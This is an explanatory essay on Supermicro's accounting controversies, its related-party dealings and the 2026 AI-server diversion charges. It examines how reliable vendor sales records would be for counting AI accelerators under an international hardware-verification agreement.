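# Supermicro's 2024 accounting and export-control controversy and the reliability of vendor sales records

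## Supermicro, its sales records and the counting of AI chips

Super Micro Computer, Inc., which trades as Supermicro, is an American server maker based in San Jose, California. It designs and assembles servers, storage systems and complete racks. Part of its recent growth has come from machines built around accelerators, which are chips, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. Supermicro buys accelerators rather than making them and sells them inside its servers, which ties it closely to Nvidia. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, describes new products timed to the release schedules of Nvidia, Intel and AMD, and lists reliance on a limited number of suppliers as a risk. Net sales were $21.97 billion that year. They reached $39.06 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the unaudited results that Supermicro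 (2026) published in August.

In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a share price falls), accused Supermicro of accounting manipulation and of evading sanctions. Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned two months later, and the company published its fiscal 2024 annual report months late. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Diversion means moving goods to a user or country other than the declared one. Supermicro is not a defendant.

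The Supermicro case matters beyond investors because any international agreement that limits AI hardware needs a way to find out how many accelerators a country holds. The companies that sell accelerators already keep sales records, including orders, invoices, shipping papers and ledger entries. Supermicro's records are a good test of how far such records can be relied on for a count, because few vendors' records have drawn as much hostile attention.

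### One accelerator's paper trail

Nvidia designs the H200, and a contract manufacturer fabricates it in one of the plants that produce cutting-edge AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of such plants at fewer than 20. When Nvidia sells an H200 to Supermicro, the sale leaves a purchase order, an invoice and an entry in Supermicro's inventory ledger.

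Supermicro then mounts the chip, typically with seven others, in a server at one of its plants in California, Taiwan, the Netherlands or Malaysia. The chip and the server have separate serial numbers, and an invoice for the finished server may list only the server's. Unless the factory keeps a record of which chips went into which server, an outsider can trace the server but not the chips in it.

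Supermicro then sells the server, either directly to large cloud and enterprise customers or indirectly through distributors, resellers and system integrators. Either way, it issues a commercial invoice and books the sale. Before a server leaves the United States, the exporter files the shipment's details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. A controlled product also needs an export license or an exemption from one, and may come with a signed statement naming the end user, the party that will operate the machine. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading.

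If the buyer is a distributor, its warehouse writes a receiving report, and the distributor then sells the server to a reseller under a new invoice. The reseller sells it to a data center operator, whose staff log its arrival and add it to the rack inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market with only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and many more small resellers scattered around the world. Distributors rarely sell directly to end customers.

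So Supermicro's invoices identify only the first buyer. The company reported more than 1,000 customers in more than 100 countries in each of the three fiscal years to June 2025, plus thousands of end users reached through intermediaries. It has some information about some of these end users, since its staff often help a reseller's customer choose a configuration, but US law gives it limited reason to collect more. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods. However, red flags in a transaction do create a duty to ask.

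### Why an agreement would want these records

Proposals for verifying an agreement on AI hardware usually start from a national declaration, in which a state lists the AI chips on its territory or under its control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes one version, based on an analogy with nuclear safeguards. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip to an international organization. Inspectors would then pick identifiers at random and ask the data center to produce the chips.

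This is cheaper than it sounds. If a state declares N chips and M of them are not where they should be, the number of random checks that will expose at least one gap with probability p is roughly

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

which is Baker's formula for a single round of inspections. With 5,000 chips missing out of 100,000, 45 checks give a 90 percent chance of hitting one.

Those checks test existence, which means that each item on a list is real. They cannot detect a chip that the state never declared, because that chip is not on the list to be sampled. Testing completeness, which means that the list omits nothing that belongs on it, requires evidence that the declaring state did not write.

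Vendors' sales records are an obvious way to check a country's declaration of its AI chips. If they show deliveries of 120,000 accelerators to a country that declares 100,000, the state has to explain the other 20,000. The gap alone doesn't prove the declaration false, since owners may have scrapped some chips or resold them abroad, and others may still be in a warehouse. If the vendors recorded serial numbers, inspectors know which chips to ask about.

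The verification literature uses this comparison less than one might expect. Baker would monitor the sales of companies that supply chip factories, looking for undeclared purchases of chip-making machines and materials. For finished chips, Baker relies mostly on inspections and surveillance and does not propose examining server makers' accounts. Scher and Thiergart combine self-reported counts and sample inspections with a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, and they would track new chips from the factory onward. They are less comfortable about the existing stock, because millions of AI chips are already in use and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Old sales records would probably be most useful for these chips, since an invoice might show what a reseller shipped three years ago, which a registry opened today cannot reconstruct.

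In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which governments would monitor customs data for imports of high-performance GPUs far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and cross-reference this data with records of large purchases. They also list ways around the scheme, including domestic chip production, the use of older chips and purchases through shell companies.

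Avellar and Grunewald make the most direct proposal, which is to take a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through its documents from manufacturer to final facility, checking that the parties, quantities and destinations match. They acknowledge that people can forge documents and that companies can hide behind obscure ownership. They also think it infeasible to follow every resale across jurisdictions, so in practice they limit the check to whether US companies and their foreign subsidiaries sell directly to prohibited customers or for restricted uses.

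Physical inspection still depends on paperwork. As Avellar and Grunewald themselves point out, inspectors can only confirm that the right chips are present if they already have a record of which chips should be there. The US government's export filings cannot serve as that record, since they add up shipments over time and do not show which chips are in a building now.

### What a chip counter asks of a sales record

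Someone who wants to count chips from a vendor's ledger has five questions about it:

1. Did the item exist?
2. When did the vendor deliver it?
3. Who bought it?
4. Where did it go?
5. Is the list complete?

An invented sale puts a nonexistent chip in the vendor's records, and could make an honest state look suspicious when inspectors can't find it. If a vendor wrongly books a sale in June for a server it delivers in August, a state that declares its holdings in July will also seem to be hiding something. The recorded buyer may be a shell company or a firm with undisclosed ties to the seller.

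Even when everyone is honest, it is easy to misread sales records as showing where servers are used. Supermicro made 40.6 percent of its fiscal 2025 sales to customers outside the United States, but that is not necessarily the share of its servers running abroad, because a company in one country can buy machines to run in another.

In the simplest cases, a count of AI chips based on sales records is incomplete because a vendor left a sale out of its books or because a vendor outside the scheme made the sale. Sales records also omit unsold hardware, whichever country it is in. Supermicro held inventories of $12.9 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $4.7 billion a year earlier, and an unknown part of that was accelerators.

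An investor reads the same ledger to check whether revenue and profit are right. The investor cares a great deal whether the customer was real and paid, but where the server ended up matters only indirectly, through fines or lost business. If a front company pays full price for a server and sends it on to a forbidden user, the revenue from that sale is still real.

Supermicro's independent directors ran an investigation after the 2026 indictment. In announcing its completion, Supermicro (2026) stated that the investigation had found no evidence that the potential diversion of restricted products made its past financial statements unreliable. This is the company's account of a review that its own board commissioned, though an outside law firm and forensic accountants did the work. Even if the account is entirely correct, it can reassure investors about the financial statements, but someone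 counting chips still would not know where the servers are.

Investors and treaty inspectors also worry about opposite errors. Investors mostly fear sales that never happened or that the company booked too early, because those make the results look better. For an inspector, a missing sale is more often the dangerous error. An auditor who has spent years looking for inflated revenue has not necessarily looked hard for missing sales.

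### From dollars to accelerators

Published accounts are in dollars, so an outsider without access to serial numbers has to convert. For servers that hold eight accelerators each, the arithmetic is

accelerators ≈ 8 × s × R / P

where R is revenue, s is the share of revenue that comes from such servers, and P is their average price. Supermicro's headline results contain R and neither of the others. Prices depend on the chip generation, the memory and networking around it, and whatever discount a large buyer negotiates. As a working assumption, and not as a quoted price, let P lie between $300,000 and $500,000. Each billion dollars of such servers then stands for 16,000 to 27,000 accelerators. All of fiscal 2026's net sales would come to between 625,000 and 1.04 million.

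Even at those prices, the estimate is an upper limit, because Supermicro also sells storage, ordinary servers, circuit boards and power supplies, and it counts software and support for its AI systems as part of server revenue. AI servers also don't all hold eight accelerators; a rack built on Nvidia's GB200 platform can hold 72. If s were one half, the estimate would halve.

Changes in profit margin distort the figure further. Supermicro reported a gross margin (the part of sales left after the cost of the goods) of 9.9 percent in the quarter to March 2026 and 17.5 percent in the quarter to June. Hardware that costs the company the same amount brings in about 9 percent more revenue at the higher margin, so an estimate that holds P fixed would count about 9 percent more chips even if the number sold had not changed.

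The timing of sales adds further uncertainty. secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026) reports net sales of $19.9 billion for the quarter to September 2026. One week of sales at that rate is about $1.5 billion, or 24,000 to 40,000 accelerators if all of it were eight-chip servers at the assumed prices. With a conversion this loose, inspectors might detect that a country's declaration is short by several hundred thousand chips, but they need records of individual machines to detect a shortfall of ten thousand.

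### Timeline

- 2006: Supermicro pleads guilty to exporting computer parts to Iran without a license.
- 2018: The Nasdaq stock exchange delists the company's shares after it fails to file financial reports on time.
- 2020: The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, settles an accounting case with Supermicro, which neither admits nor denies the findings.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100.
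- October 2023: The scheme to divert servers to China begins around this time, according to the later indictment.
- August 2024: Hindenburg Research publishes its allegations, and Supermicro delays its annual report.
- October 2024: Ernst & Young resigns as auditor.
- December 2024: A special committee of Supermicro's board reports that it found no evidence of misconduct by management.
- February 2025: Supermicro files its overdue reports, within the extension that Nasdaq had granted.
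- August 2025: The annual report for fiscal 2025 discloses that the company's internal controls over financial reporting were not effective.
- December 2025: The contractor Ting-Wei Sun helps stage dummy servers for a US government inspection, according to the indictment.
- March 2026: Prosecutors charge Sun, the co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang.
- August 2026: The independent directors complete their investigation and, Supermicro announces, find no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme.
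- October 2026: Sun pleads guilty to four counts, as AsiaOne reported. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

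## When a shipment counts as a sale

A vendor dates its sales by revenue recognition rules, which determine when a company may book a sale and were not designed for counting chips. For hardware, the date usually depends on when the buyer takes ownership, which the contract's shipping terms set. Ownership passes when the goods leave the seller's dock under FOB ("free on board") shipping point terms, and when they arrive under FOB destination terms.

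Suppose a server leaves California on June 29 and reaches a customer in Germany on July 6. Under FOB destination, a seller that books the sale in June has made a cutoff error, because the sale is real but recorded in the wrong period. Supermicro's fiscal year ends on June 30, so this error would put the revenue in the wrong annual report. Under FOB shipping point, the June entry is correct even though the server has not yet reached Germany. Accounting rules also allow a company, under strict conditions, to book a sale of goods that it is still storing at the buyer's request. A ledger with no accounting errors can therefore show a server in a country well before it arrives there.

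At the end of a quarter on June 30, a vendor's ledger can look the same whether a sale was recorded before the server arrived, will later be returned, or was made up, with no customer or no server behind the invoice. By the autumn, the early sale has become accurate because the server has arrived, but the made-up sale is still false. If the customer sent the server back, the entry is wrong unless the vendor has recorded a return that cancels the sale.

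Channel stuffing can lead to any of these except pure invention, because the chips exist and are shipped. *Super Micro*, the August 2024 report by the short seller Hindenburg Research, defines it as inflating sales by shipping and invoicing too much to distributors or customers who may not have ordered the goods, needed them or been able to sell them. A distributor with too much stock may pay late, demand to return it, or leave it in a warehouse for months.

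### The SEC's findings in 2020

On August 25, 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued orders against Supermicro, its former finance chief Howard Hideshima and its chief executive Charles Liang. All three settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Charles Liang* (2020) describes how the company booked revenue too early from at least fiscal 2015 through 2017. Executives pressed employees to maximize revenue before each quarter closed. Supermicro also relied on salespeople to spot contract terms that affected when the company could record a sale, but did not train them to do so.

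According to the SEC, Supermicro did the following:

- It sent goods to third-party warehouses at the end of a quarter and paid for storage until the customer took delivery.
- It asked freight forwarders to hold goods until the customer was ready for them.
- It booked some sales while the goods were still in its own warehouse.
- It shipped goods before the date that the customer had specified.
- It booked sales on shipment to a large customer whose purchase orders specified FOB destination. This brought forward more than $45 million of revenue.
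- It booked sales before customers with a contractual right to reject the goods had accepted them.
- It shipped goods that employees knew were incomplete or wrongly assembled.
- It booked sales on shipment to a distributor that was regularly months late in paying, despite repeated information that the distributor's ability to pay depended on its own customers paying first. This brought forward more than $150 million.
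- It booked sales while holding on to the bills of lading, without which a customer ordinarily cannot collect the goods.
- It booked some extended warranties at the time of sale instead of spreading them over the warranty term.

Hindenburg Research puts the total in the SEC's findings at over $200 million. The two practices with stated amounts account for more than $195 million of that.

Most of that money would not affect a count of chips. The distributor accounts for the largest sum, and the SEC objected that Supermicro should have waited for payment before booking that revenue. An accelerator in the distributor's warehouse would have existed whether or not the distributor paid for it. Extended warranties involve no hardware, but they would inflate an estimate that converts revenue into chips.

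The sales that Supermicro booked from warehouses are more serious, because the ledger showed sales to customers who did not yet have the goods. The incomplete shipments could also matter, because if the missing parts were accelerators, a server invoiced with eight chips would have shipped with fewer.

A server may be sitting in a port in the buyer's country while the seller still holds the bill of lading needed to release it. An accountant would not yet count this as a sale. But if an agreement requires a state to declare every accelerator on its territory, the state must declare the ones in that server too. Correcting the accounts by removing the sale would then make the sales record a worse guide to what is in the country.

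Supermicro also understated its expenses, in part by paying for storage at the end of quarters with some of the money it had set aside for its customers' marketing, without the customers' approval. In its press release, the SEC (2020) mentions Christmas gifts as another use of this money. Anyone searching the company's storage costs for signs of undelivered servers might have missed the storage bills, because Supermicro had charged them to the marketing money.

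Supermicro paid a penalty of $17.5 million. Hideshima paid $260,844 in disgorgement, $40,212 in interest and a $50,000 penalty, according to the SEC's distribution notice, *In the Matter of Super Micro Computer, Inc.* The SEC put these payments into a fund for investors who had lost money. Liang had to give the company $2,122,000 in profits from selling its shares, although the SEC did not charge him with misconduct. The law it relied on requires a chief executive to return such profits after a restatement that results from misconduct, even if he or she took no part in it.

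By then, Supermicro had already lost its stock market listing because of the accounting problems. It could not file its annual report for fiscal 2017 on time, and it filed no annual or quarterly reports until May 2019. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares in August 2018, which is what people usually mean by the 2018 delisting. The formal delisting lasted from March 2019 to January 2020.

It is not in dispute that Supermicro's accounts were wrong. In November 2018 the company itself decided that its published accounts for fiscal 2015 to 2017 were unreliable, and it restated them six months later. When it settled, it announced that no corrections beyond this restatement were necessary. But nobody has admitted the SEC's findings about how the accounts came to be wrong, including what employees knew about particular shipments.

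The revenue findings in the SEC's order are nearly all about real goods that Supermicro recorded as sold too soon. The order does not describe any invented customers or nonexistent servers. Hindenburg Research quotes a former sales director who had heard that Supermicro would ship products to "dark" warehouses at the end of a quarter and bring them back in the next. That would be worse than what the SEC found, since a product that comes back was never really sold. But the account is secondhand, and the SEC described the use of warehouses in some detail without reporting that goods came back.

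### Claims that it happened again

Bob Luong had worked at Supermicro since 2012 and led its global services team. In April 2024 he sued the company and Liang, claiming they had retaliated against him for objecting to improper accounting. *Super Micro whistleblower doubles down on claim he was fired* (Gerut, 2024) describes allegations that closely resemble the SEC's earlier findings. Luong alleges that Supermicro recognized millions of dollars in revenue before delivering the goods, and that it deliberately shipped incomplete equipment to improve its results. He also alleges that it booked revenue early on deals with a distributor run by Liang's brother.

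According to Hindenburg Research's summary of the complaint, he also claims that Supermicro classed service revenue as hardware revenue in the quarter ending December 2020 to raise its reported profit margins. If this is true, chip estimates based on hardware sales would be too high, because some of the revenue counted as hardware came from services.

Luong says he took his concerns to Kevin Bauer, then the finance chief, in December 2020 and January 2021. Bauer, who had joined in 2018 and helped the company restate its accounts and return to Nasdaq, resigned at the end of January 2021. He would be an obvious witness if the case went to trial. Luong filed an internal complaint in March 2022, went on involuntary leave that October and lost his job in April 2023.

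Supermicro denies the allegations. It says its human resources department received a complaint in July 2022 that Luong was bullying two people who reported to him. It also says he refused to cooperate with the investigation and was often absent. Luong's lawyer responds that he had only asked for the finance chief to attend his interview.

The lawsuit has so far been mostly about procedure. In November 2024 a judge sent Luong's claims under California law to arbitration and paused the federal claim, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Ex-Director Must Arbitrate State Employment Claims* (2024). Luong then dropped the state claims. Supermicro and Liang asked the court to throw out the rest, largely because of a fax. Luong's lawyers had sent his original complaint to a California state office instead of the federal agency responsible, and the defendants argued that a complaint the agency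 never received did not count as filed. In June 2025 the judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the relevant regulation, the date of sending the fax was enough. (FOB destination would have gone the other way.)

That ruling allowed the retaliation claim to proceed but did not decide whether Supermicro's accounting was correct. A verdict for Luong might not settle that question either, because the statute protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of securities law. He could win without proving that Supermicro booked any sale too early.

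Shareholders have had less success. Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed, for now, a suit accusing Supermicro of violating its earlier settlement with the SEC. The judge found the allegations too vague, which does not establish that they are false.

Hindenburg Research published its report four months after Luong sued. It had spent three months interviewing former employees, customers and distributors, and reading court and trade records. It disclosed at the top of the report that it held a short position in Supermicro's shares, so it stood to profit if readers believed the report and sold. That is a reason to expect that Hindenburg chose the most damaging interviews and read the ambiguous remarks in them in the worst light, though it doesn't make the interviews false.

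The interview that comes closest to describing improper sales is with a former salesperson, who described asking a contact at Avnet or Tech Data, two large distributors, for a forecast of, say, 50 units. Supermicro would then ship part of the order, and about 45 days later the distributor would come up with a reason why the rest had fallen through. The salesperson called this only "Accounting problem maybe." The accounts might be right, even if the forecast was unrealistic, as long as Supermicro booked only the units it shipped, but if it booked all 50, it recorded sales that never happened.

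A salesperson at Avnet told Hindenburg Research that Supermicro's products regularly built up in Avnet's inventory, while Dell's products did not because customers had already paid for them. A distributor could see such a buildup from either channel stuffing or ordinary stocking. Avnet had paid for the Supermicro goods, and the salesperson seemed to find the arrangement convenient because Avnet could build what it wanted from the stock.

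Hindenburg Research also cites two customers who received defective goods near the end of a quarter. An employee of Genesis Cloud said AI servers that arrived in June 2023 turned out to be pre-production units. An employee of Crusoe, another cloud company, said roughly 40 percent of the GPUs failed in an order of 1,000 shipped in March 2024. The GPUs worked after Crusoe's staff removed, cleaned and reinstalled them. Neither interviewee, as quoted, knew when Supermicro had booked the revenue. Many companies ship heavily at the end of a quarter, so the dates alone are weak evidence. Both customers did receive their servers, and a count of Crusoe's GPUs would have been correct even before the repair.

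The evidence for these allegations consists of anonymous interviews and Luong's complaint, with no invoices or shipping papers from the quarters in question. Hindenburg Research presents the interviews as corroborating Luong, but outsiders can't tell how much the interviewees knew independently of him or of one another. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro's own review in 2024 found no evidence of fraud. The allegations describe practices that Supermicro is known to have used before, but they fall well short of proving that it resumed them.

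The report has stronger evidence for the return of former executives, because it cites company announcements and online profiles. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the co-founder whom prosecutors charged in 2026, was senior vice president of international sales during the period the SEC examined. Liaw resigned in January 2018, returned as a consultant in May 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. A vice president of sales who left in March 2018 returned in October 2020, less than two months after the settlement. The former head of worldwide sales also seems to have come back in some role. A Taiwanese university's account of an April 2024 meeting gives this person's title as deputy chief executive, while another article about the meeting lists it as "consultant".

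In 2023 Hideshima, the only one of the four the SEC charged, became a consultant to a supplier led by Liang's brother. Gerut adds that Supermicro's review counted a consulting agreement between the company and its former finance chief as a lapse, and that Supermicro has ended the agreement.

One former salesperson told Hindenburg Research that "almost all" of the people responsible had returned. That is an opinion about who was responsible, and the SEC made no such finding against the three sales executives. The rehiring still matters when judging how far to trust the company's records, because the SEC had blamed pressure to close sales by the end of the quarter and weak controls over the salespeople who entered the terms. Bringing back senior people from that sales organization weakens the argument that the company had ended the practices by changing its management, though it doesn't show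 that the practices resumed.

### A thousand servers on June 30

Suppose a vendor's records show 1,000 servers, each with eight accelerators, delivered to customers in one country by June 30, but on that date 80 of the servers are still in a warehouse outside the country. They arrive in July, and in August the customers send 30 of them back.

| Date | Servers in the vendor's record | Servers in the country | Excess in the record, in accelerators |
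|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 1,000 | 920 | 640 |
| July 31 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| August 31, if the vendor has not recorded the returns | 1,000 | 970 | 240 |
| August 31, if it has | 970 | 970 | 0 |

Suppose an honest state declares 7,360 accelerators on June 30, but the vendor's record shows 8,000. Inspectors who trusted the record would think the state was hiding 640 chips. By Baker's formula for random inspections, if 8 percent of the listed servers are absent, asking to see only 28 of them gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

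The warehouse's location can reverse this result. If the warehouse is inside the country and the agreement covers everything on the state's territory, the correct declaration is 8,000, so the vendor's record gives the right count even though its accounts are wrong.

The July figures show why early sales are the easiest of these errors to live with. Inspectors can compare the June 30 declaration with dates of arrival instead of invoice dates, or they can wait a month and look again. Returns need more attention because they add up. At any date,

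excess in the record = servers booked but not yet delivered + all past returns that nobody recorded

If the vendor repeats this pattern every quarter for three years, with 1,000 sales, 80 late deliveries and 30 unrecorded returns each time, its record on the final June 30 shows 12,000 servers. Sales recorded early still account for only 80 of the excess, because the late deliveries from previous quarters have since arrived. The unrecorded returns from the previous 11 quarters add another 330. The record is therefore too high by 410 servers, or 3,280 accelerators, and about four-fifths of the excess comes from returns.

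If the vendor resells the returned machines abroad, the 30 servers from a single quarter would appear in the records of two countries, and their 240 accelerators would be counted twice. The duplication would be visible in serial numbers but not in totals of dollars or units.

Unrecorded returns and sales that never happened matter most for a running count, because neither error corrects itself with time. The SEC found neither at Supermicro. A cutoff error matters when inspectors compare a vendor's record with a declaration made on a particular day, but much less if they can see when the servers arrived. Late payment by a distributor hardly matters. Excess stock at a distributor doesn't change the number of chips in the world, but it can put them in the wrong country if the distributor sells across borders.

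All the errors in the example make a country appear to hold more accelerators than it does. A vendor could make the opposite error by delivering servers in June and booking them in July, perhaps because it has already met its target for the quarter. This would leave delivered chips out of the June total, but the SEC's case against Supermicro was about revenue booked too early.

A cheating state could still benefit from early booking. If inspectors know that vendors often record deliveries too soon, a state that has hidden 640 accelerators can claim they are still in a warehouse, and the claim will be plausible for a few weeks. Inspectors would have to ask which warehouse and check with the company that runs it.

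## Trade with companies run by the chief executive's family

Checking with the company that runs the warehouse only helps if that company has no reason to back up the seller. Supermicro leases some of its warehouse space from Ablecom, a Taiwanese manufacturer run by Steve Liang, a brother of Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang.

This makes Ablecom a related party, the accounting term for a person or company whose ties to a firm could influence the terms of their dealings. An unrelated buyer won't want to pay for servers that haven't arrived, so when it confirms a sale, the seller's auditor has evidence from someone with different interests. If the brother of the seller's chief executive runs the buyer, that confirmation is not independent. The two companies could agree on a false date or quantity, and the invoice, receipt and confirmation letter would all match. Trade between related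 parties is legal and common, but matching documents are weaker evidence of a sale than they would be between unrelated companies.

Supermicro reports that, as of June 2025, Steve Liang and his family owned about 35 percent of Ablecom, and Charles Liang and his wife, the Supermicro director Sara Liu, owned about 10.5 percent. Ablecom holds about 15 percent of Compuware, a second Taiwanese manufacturer, which is run by another brother, Bill Liang. Liaw, the co-founder charged in 2026, has a sibling who owns part of both companies. Charles Liang also owes about $16.8 million to Steve Liang's wife, who lent him money in 2018 when banks called in loans he had secured with Supermicro shares. A former Ablecom engineer told Hindenburg Research that Charles Liang hosts a monthly operations meeting for all three companies.

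### Parts that go out and come back

Ablecom mainly makes chassis, the metal cases that hold a server's parts. It made 95.4 percent of the chassis that Supermicro bought in fiscal 2025. Compuware makes power supplies, motherboards and other circuit boards.

Compuware buys most of the components for a motherboard from Supermicro, assembles them, and sells the finished board back. Supermicro pays what it charged for the components, plus a manufacturing fee and some other costs. Ablecom makes chassis under a similar arrangement, using parts such as power supplies that Supermicro provides. If Supermicro sold those parts to Ablecom, it pays the same price for them when it buys the finished chassis. Supermicro states that it books no revenue when it sells components to either firm for this purpose. Its purchases of power supplies from Compuware are closer to ordinary purchases, because Compuware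 buys most of the materials elsewhere.

Hindenburg Research called these relationships "oddly circular" and asked why a company with so much factory space would outsource the work. Electronics companies often buy components themselves and pay a contractor to assemble them, but it is unusual for the contractors to belong largely to the chief executive's relatives.

Hindenburg's figure of $983 million paid to the two firms over three years matches Supermicro's accounts. The reported inventory purchases for fiscal 2021 to 2023 add up to $983.1 million, split almost evenly between the two. Another $34.3 million went on design work, tooling and other items. Annual inventory purchases then rose to $550.1 million in fiscal 2024 and $650.1 million in fiscal 2025.

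This trade has shrunk relative to Supermicro's size, though. Hindenburg put it at about 7 percent of the cost of sales over the three earlier years. It was about 3 percent in fiscal 2025, based on the sales and gross margin that Supermicro reported. The share probably fell because accelerators, which neither firm makes, took up more of Supermicro's spending.

Hindenburg Research calculated from shipping records for January 2020 to June 2024 that about 99.8 percent of Ablecom's exports to the United States, by weight, and 99.7 percent of Compuware's went to Supermicro. These figures are based on weight rather than revenue, and they exclude any sales the two firms make in Taiwan, where they share a campus with Supermicro. The former engineer said Supermicro accounted for about 90 percent of Ablecom's revenue, while Supermicro says only that it accounts for a majority.

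Compuware's business is less clear. Supermicro reports that Compuware gets most of its net sales from selling Supermicro products to others, but in fiscal 2025 Compuware bought only $30.2 million of products from Supermicro and sold it $328.3 million of parts. Compuware may count only its fee as sales on the boards it sells back to Supermicro, although this would have to account for a very large gap. Supermicro's statement may instead be left over from an earlier year. Compuware's accounts might settle the question, but they are not public.

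Investors worry mostly about the prices. If the brothers charge too little, Supermicro's profits look better than they should, and if they charge too much, shareholders' money goes to the family. Supermicro says its audit committee reviews related-party transactions and that it sells to Compuware on terms similar to those for other distributors. It also warns investors that it may bargain less hard with the two firms than with unrelated companies. One former sales director told Hindenburg that staff were not free to buy chassis from American manufacturers. None of this would change a count of chips, because the price of a chassis doesn't affect how many accelerators it holds.

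### Counting the same accelerator twice

Buying back goods could distort a count of accelerators if the goods included them. Suppose a server maker invoices a contractor for 1,000 accelerators, which the contractor will mount on boards. By June 30 the server maker has bought back 800 of them and sold customers finished servers containing 600 of those.

| Method | Calculation | Accelerators counted |
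|---|---|---|
| Add up every sales invoice | 1,000 + 600 | 1,600 |
| Subtract what came back | 1,000 − 800 + 600 | 800 |
| Count only sales booked as revenue | 600 | 600 |

Only 1,000 accelerators exist, and the first method counts 600 of them twice. Subtracting the purchases from the sales gives the 800 that have left the server maker, of which 200 are at the contractor and 600 are with customers. The remaining 200 are in the server maker's own stock. Counting only revenue, as Supermicro's accounting would for this trade, also avoids the double count but leaves out the 200 at the contractor. If the contractor is abroad, its country should have declared those 200.

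Inspectors counting servers would have to separate Supermicro's shipments to Compuware for assembly from those for resale. Compuware is also an authorized distributor of Supermicro products in Taiwan, China and Australia, and the products it buys in that role normally don't return to Supermicro. Supermicro's total sales to Compuware minus its total purchases from Compuware came to minus $298 million in fiscal 2025, a figure that can't be used to count servers. To separate the shipments, inspectors would have to rely on information from the two companies, which are run by brothers.

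There is no public evidence that Supermicro mislabeled such shipments, and Luong's complaint is about the timing of sales to a brother's distributorship. Serial numbers would be a better check than the labels, as with returned servers.

This trade has little direct effect on accelerator counts because most of it is in chassis, power supplies and boards. Supermicro reports sales of $42.3 million to all its related parties in fiscal 2025, about 0.2 percent of its net sales. Even if all those sales were eight-accelerator servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each, they would include only about 700 to 1,100 accelerators.

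Compuware may have had a bigger effect by referring a customer to Supermicro. In fiscal 2025 Supermicro agreed to pay Compuware a finder's fee of about $1.6 million, equal to 1 percent of net sales to that customer. That implies sales of about $160 million, or 2,600 to 4,300 accelerators on the same assumptions. A list of sales by buyer would show the customer's name but not Compuware's.

The family ties do more harm by weakening a possible check on whether the vendor's sales records are complete. Every server needs a chassis, so a chassis maker's delivery records could expose servers that a vendor had left out of its books. If the chassis maker had delivered 12,000 chassis for eight-accelerator servers and the vendor could account for only 10,000, including unused ones, inspectors could ask about the other 2,000. A company run by the chief executive's brother supplies nearly all of Supermicro's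 chassis, so this comparison would be much less convincing there.

### The relationships that Hindenburg called undisclosed

Supermicro had disclosed its trade with Ablecom and Compuware before Hindenburg Research wrote about it. Hindenburg also alleged that the company had failed to disclose dealings with several other firms connected to the chief executive's family.

Two of these are Aeon Lighting Technology and Aeon Biotech, which belong almost entirely to a third brother, James Liang. Both advertised server products or services and gave addresses on the campus that Supermicro shares with Ablecom. A former Supermicro sales director agreed that Aeon was a supplier, but only after Hindenburg's researcher brought up the name. In its fiscal 2025 report, Supermicro describes Aeon Lighting as a very small customer. It sold Aeon Lighting about $0.1 million of products through a system integrator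 in fiscal 2024 and had no transactions with it the following year. Both accounts could be true if Aeon supplied parts to Ablecom, whose website lists Aeon Lighting as part of its group, and those parts reached Supermicro inside Ablecom's chassis.

There is less evidence about Ablestnet. Bill Liang is a director of Ablestnet in Hong Kong and chairs a similarly named company in Taiwan that shares a building with Compuware. Hindenburg found advertisements for Ablestnet servers with chassis identical to Supermicro's, one of which used the same stock photograph, and concluded that the companies appeared to be suppliers or resellers. It cited no invoice or shipment between them and Supermicro. Ablestnet could have bought the goods from Compuware, in which case Supermicro's ledger would correctly name Compuware as the buyer. The related-party note in Supermicro's fiscal 2025 report mentions neither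 Ablestnet nor Aeon Biotech.

Hindenburg had a stronger case about Leadtek, a Taiwanese maker of graphics cards and workstations. Ablecom and Compuware bought about 30 percent of Leadtek in late 2023, and Steve and Bill Liang joined its board. Hindenburg found no mention of Leadtek in Supermicro's filings up to August 2024, but Supermicro had not yet published an annual report covering the period after the purchase. Supermicro now discloses the relationship and says it had no duty to do so before the brothers' companies invested. Supermicro sold Leadtek $1.4 million of servers in fiscal 2024 and $0.7 million in fiscal 2025, and bought $2.1 million of graphics cards from it in the first year and $0.5 million in the second.

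These sums are small, but Leadtek shows how a server can be missing from a server maker's sales records. A Leadtek spokesperson told Hindenburg Research that the company combines a Supermicro motherboard with an Ablecom case and a Compuware power supply. If Leadtek then adds accelerators bought elsewhere, Supermicro's ledger shows only the sale of a motherboard. The same can happen with any customer that builds its own servers, whether or not it is a related party.

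The special committee's failure to find misconduct in 2024 offers some reassurance that nobody deliberately hid these relationships.

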